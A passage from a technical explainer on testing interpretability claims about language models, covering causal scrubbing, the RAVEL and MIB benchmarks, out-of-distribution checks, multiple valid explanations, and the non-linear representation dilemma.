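Causal scrubbing, which researchers at Redwood Research proposed in 2022, tests a hypothesis by replacing everything it treats as irrelevant and predicting that the behaviour will stay the same. Suppose the hypothesis is that channel 8.10.1 in GPT-2 small carries only the order of two names. On "John and Mary went to the store. John gave a drink to", the experimenter replaces the channel's activity with its activity on a sentence about Tom and Alice in which Tom is the giver and also comes first. If the hypothesis includes the claim that the head's other channels don't matter here, the experimenter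 can replace their activity with activity from any text. If the model's preference for "Mary" then weakens, the hypothesis is incomplete.

The usual score is the share of performance that survives,

$$
\frac{L_{\text{random}}-L_{\text{scrubbed}}}{L_{\text{random}}-L_{\text{model}}},
$$

where $L$ is the loss. If the model's loss is 0.5, replacing everything at random raises it to 3.0, and the scrubbed model has a loss of 1.0, the score is 80 per cent. A vague hypothesis can score well too. One that treats every detail as relevant allows no replacements and scores 100 per cent.

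Neither method requires a separate measurement of side effects, but RAVEL, a 2024 benchmark by Huang, Wu and colleagues, includes one. It tests whether an intervention can change one attribute of an entity without changing others. For example, a patch from Tokyo to Paris should make the model place Paris in Japan but still in Europe. RAVEL measures how often the target attribute changes as intended and, separately, how often the other attributes stay the same.

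The two scores should be reported separately as well as averaged, because patches that fail in opposite ways can both average about 50 per cent. A patch that does nothing scores 0 on the first and 100 per cent on the second, while one that replaces everything about Paris could score 100 per cent on the first and close to 0 on the second. RAVEL's second score covers only the listed attributes, so it cannot replace a wider search for side effects. For the festival head, a small version of this test could count how often a patch changes the holiday associated with "pumpkin" and how often it leaves place-name links intact.

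The Mechanistic Interpretability Benchmark (MIB; Mueller, Geiger and colleagues, 2025) compares methods for finding the components and links that carry out a task, and methods for finding where a model stores a particular variable. Methods that estimate each link's effect or train a mask over the links were best at finding the components and links for a task. Distributed alignment search was best at locating variables, and sparse autoencoder features were no better than ordinary neurons. Trained directions may still be dormant, so an untrained singular vector could score lower yet be easier to interpret as part of the model's normal route.

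### Predictions on new inputs

An explanation that works on one set of texts may fail on others. Li, Kaufmann and colleagues (2025), in *Can Interpretation Predict Behavior on Unseen Data?*, trained 270 small transformers to classify strings of brackets. In the training data, every acceptable string had equal numbers of opening and closing brackets and nested them properly, while every unacceptable string failed both conditions. A model could therefore learn either rule. The test strings had equal numbers of opening and closing brackets but in the wrong order, as in ")(", so a model's answers showed which rule it had learned.

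In some models, an attention head separated positions where closing brackets had outnumbered opening ones from positions where they had not. Models with a head that did this on familiar strings usually applied the nesting rule to new strings. For many of these heads, an ablation contradicted the obvious explanation that they help carry out the rule.

The researchers forced every head to spread its attention evenly. This lowered accuracy on new strings, measured by the nesting rule, in models whose heads always attended more to the violations. But it raised accuracy in models with a more common kind of head, which switched its preference depending on whether the string ended in a violation. Models with these heads were more likely to follow the nesting rule, even though the heads made them follow it less well. Ablating heads one at a time gave the same pattern.

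So an explanation can predict behaviour correctly and still be wrong about the cause. Li and colleagues argue that a good prediction is enough for some purposes, but choosing an intervention also requires knowing the cause, because someone who amplified these heads to strengthen the nesting rule would probably weaken it.

The ablation also lowered accuracy on familiar strings by only 0.6 per cent on average, and its effects on familiar and new strings were weakly correlated (0.24). Li and colleagues suggest that backup routes compensate for the ablation on familiar data but become unreliable on other data. If the same is true of language models, a channel that seems safe to delete on ordinary text may matter a great deal on unusual text.

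An older study of a much larger model shows how changing the inputs can reveal the limits of a label. In 2023, Lieberum and colleagues studied how Chinchilla, a 70-billion-parameter model from Google DeepMind, answers multiple-choice questions. They found heads that attend from the end of the prompt to the letter of the correct answer and copy it. They compressed these heads' queries and keys to three dimensions, using singular vectors of the activations instead of the weights. These dimensions are therefore not attention channels in the sense used here. Patching in the resulting attention worked as well as patching in attention from the full queries and keys.

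This looked like a compact code for the first, second, third or fourth item in a list. The number three is less surprising than it seems, because four groups of keys, measured from their common average, can differ along at most three directions. To test the idea, Lieberum and colleagues changed the prompts. Changing the separators and removing the introduction had little effect. But when they replaced A, B, C and D with random capital letters such as O, E, B and P, the compressed version recovered only a third to a half of the loss. The queries and keys still pointed in roughly the same directions, but they were closer to the average.

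The heads therefore seem to combine a general code for position in a list with something specific to the letters A to D. With numbers instead of letters, the heads contributed little and the model did badly, so that version could not test the explanation. An experimenter using only ordinary questions would have had no reason to doubt the simpler label. The festival label needs similar tests, such as with "turkey" and "Thanksgiving" or with a holiday invented in the prompt.

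### Several explanations for one result

More than one explanation can pass these tests. In *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025) trained a network with two hidden layers of three units each to compute exclusive-or, which is true when exactly one of two inputs is true. The network was small enough for them to check every possible subset of its units and connections, and 85 subsets computed exclusive-or perfectly when run alone. On average, each of these subsets had 535.8 valid interpretations as a series of logic gates.

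Interchange interventions can support several explanations of the same network. Méloux and colleagues used them to test two algorithms and found 159 ways of matching the algorithms' variables to the network's activations with perfect accuracy, including some for each algorithm. In experiments on other networks, the number of explanations grew with network size, and fewer than 2 per cent of the networks had exactly one perfect match.

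Training the network on more tasks at once, up to about four, reduced the number of explanations. Exclusive-or also has only four possible inputs (apart from added noise), so there are few cases in which rival explanations could give different results. Language models handle far more varied tasks and inputs, so the problem may be less severe in them. But Méloux and colleagues argue that anyone who expects it to disappear in larger models has to show why. They found 3,209 perfect subsets in just the last layers of a larger network that distinguished handwritten zeros from ones.

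They discuss two main responses. One is to accept several explanations if each is good enough for its purpose, such as prediction or control. The other is to require more of an explanation, such as a causal reason for leaving out any component. For interventions on channels, the choice depends on whether the rival explanations predict different side effects. Suppose one explanation is that a channel matches festivals, and another is that it matches anything associated with October. Both predict that deleting the channel will weaken the link between "pumpkin" and "Halloween". Only the first predicts a weaker link between "turkey" and "Thanksgiving", and only the second predicts a weaker link between "leaves" and "October". If two explanations predict the same effects for every edit and text of interest, choosing between them makes no practical difference.

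Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025) raise a more basic objection in *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma*. An interchange test needs a map from a network's activations to an algorithm's variables. They prove that if there is no limit on how complicated the map can be, almost any algorithm can be matched to almost any network that gives the right answers. The main conditions are that each layer keeps all the information about the input and can produce every possible output.

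In the proof, if an activation still identifies the whole input, the map can compute the value the algorithm's variable should have, whether or not the network ever computes it. After a swap, the map can select an activation that makes the network produce the required output. The map then performs the computation that the experimenter attributes to the network.

In practice, Sutter and colleagues used a flexible map to match an algorithm to Pythia models with random weights, and reached 100 per cent interchange accuracy on the two-name task. The algorithm's only variable was which of the two names was repeated. They also matched it to trained models with 31 and 70 million parameters, which could not do the task. Linear maps came close to perfect accuracy only in a fully trained model that could do the task.

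Sutter and colleagues note that their theorem guarantees only that a map exists. The map may be extremely overfitted, and the theorem does not guarantee that anyone could learn it from limited data or that it would work on new inputs. Testing on new inputs is therefore a partial defence, though the maps for random networks also passed on held-out examples. Comparing the result with a random network and restricting the map are also partial defences. They accept that linear maps avoid the problem, but object that nobody has shown that networks store all their information linearly.

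That objection is weaker for attention channels. A head multiplies its normalised input by fixed matrices, so it can read only linear functions of each token's normalised input. A channel's singular vectors also come directly from the weights, without training a map to produce the desired answers. A restriction to linear maps is harder to justify later in the path, where MLPs may combine the head's output with other information nonlinearly. If a linear test fails there, the explanation could be wrong, or the information could still be present but no longer linearly encoded.
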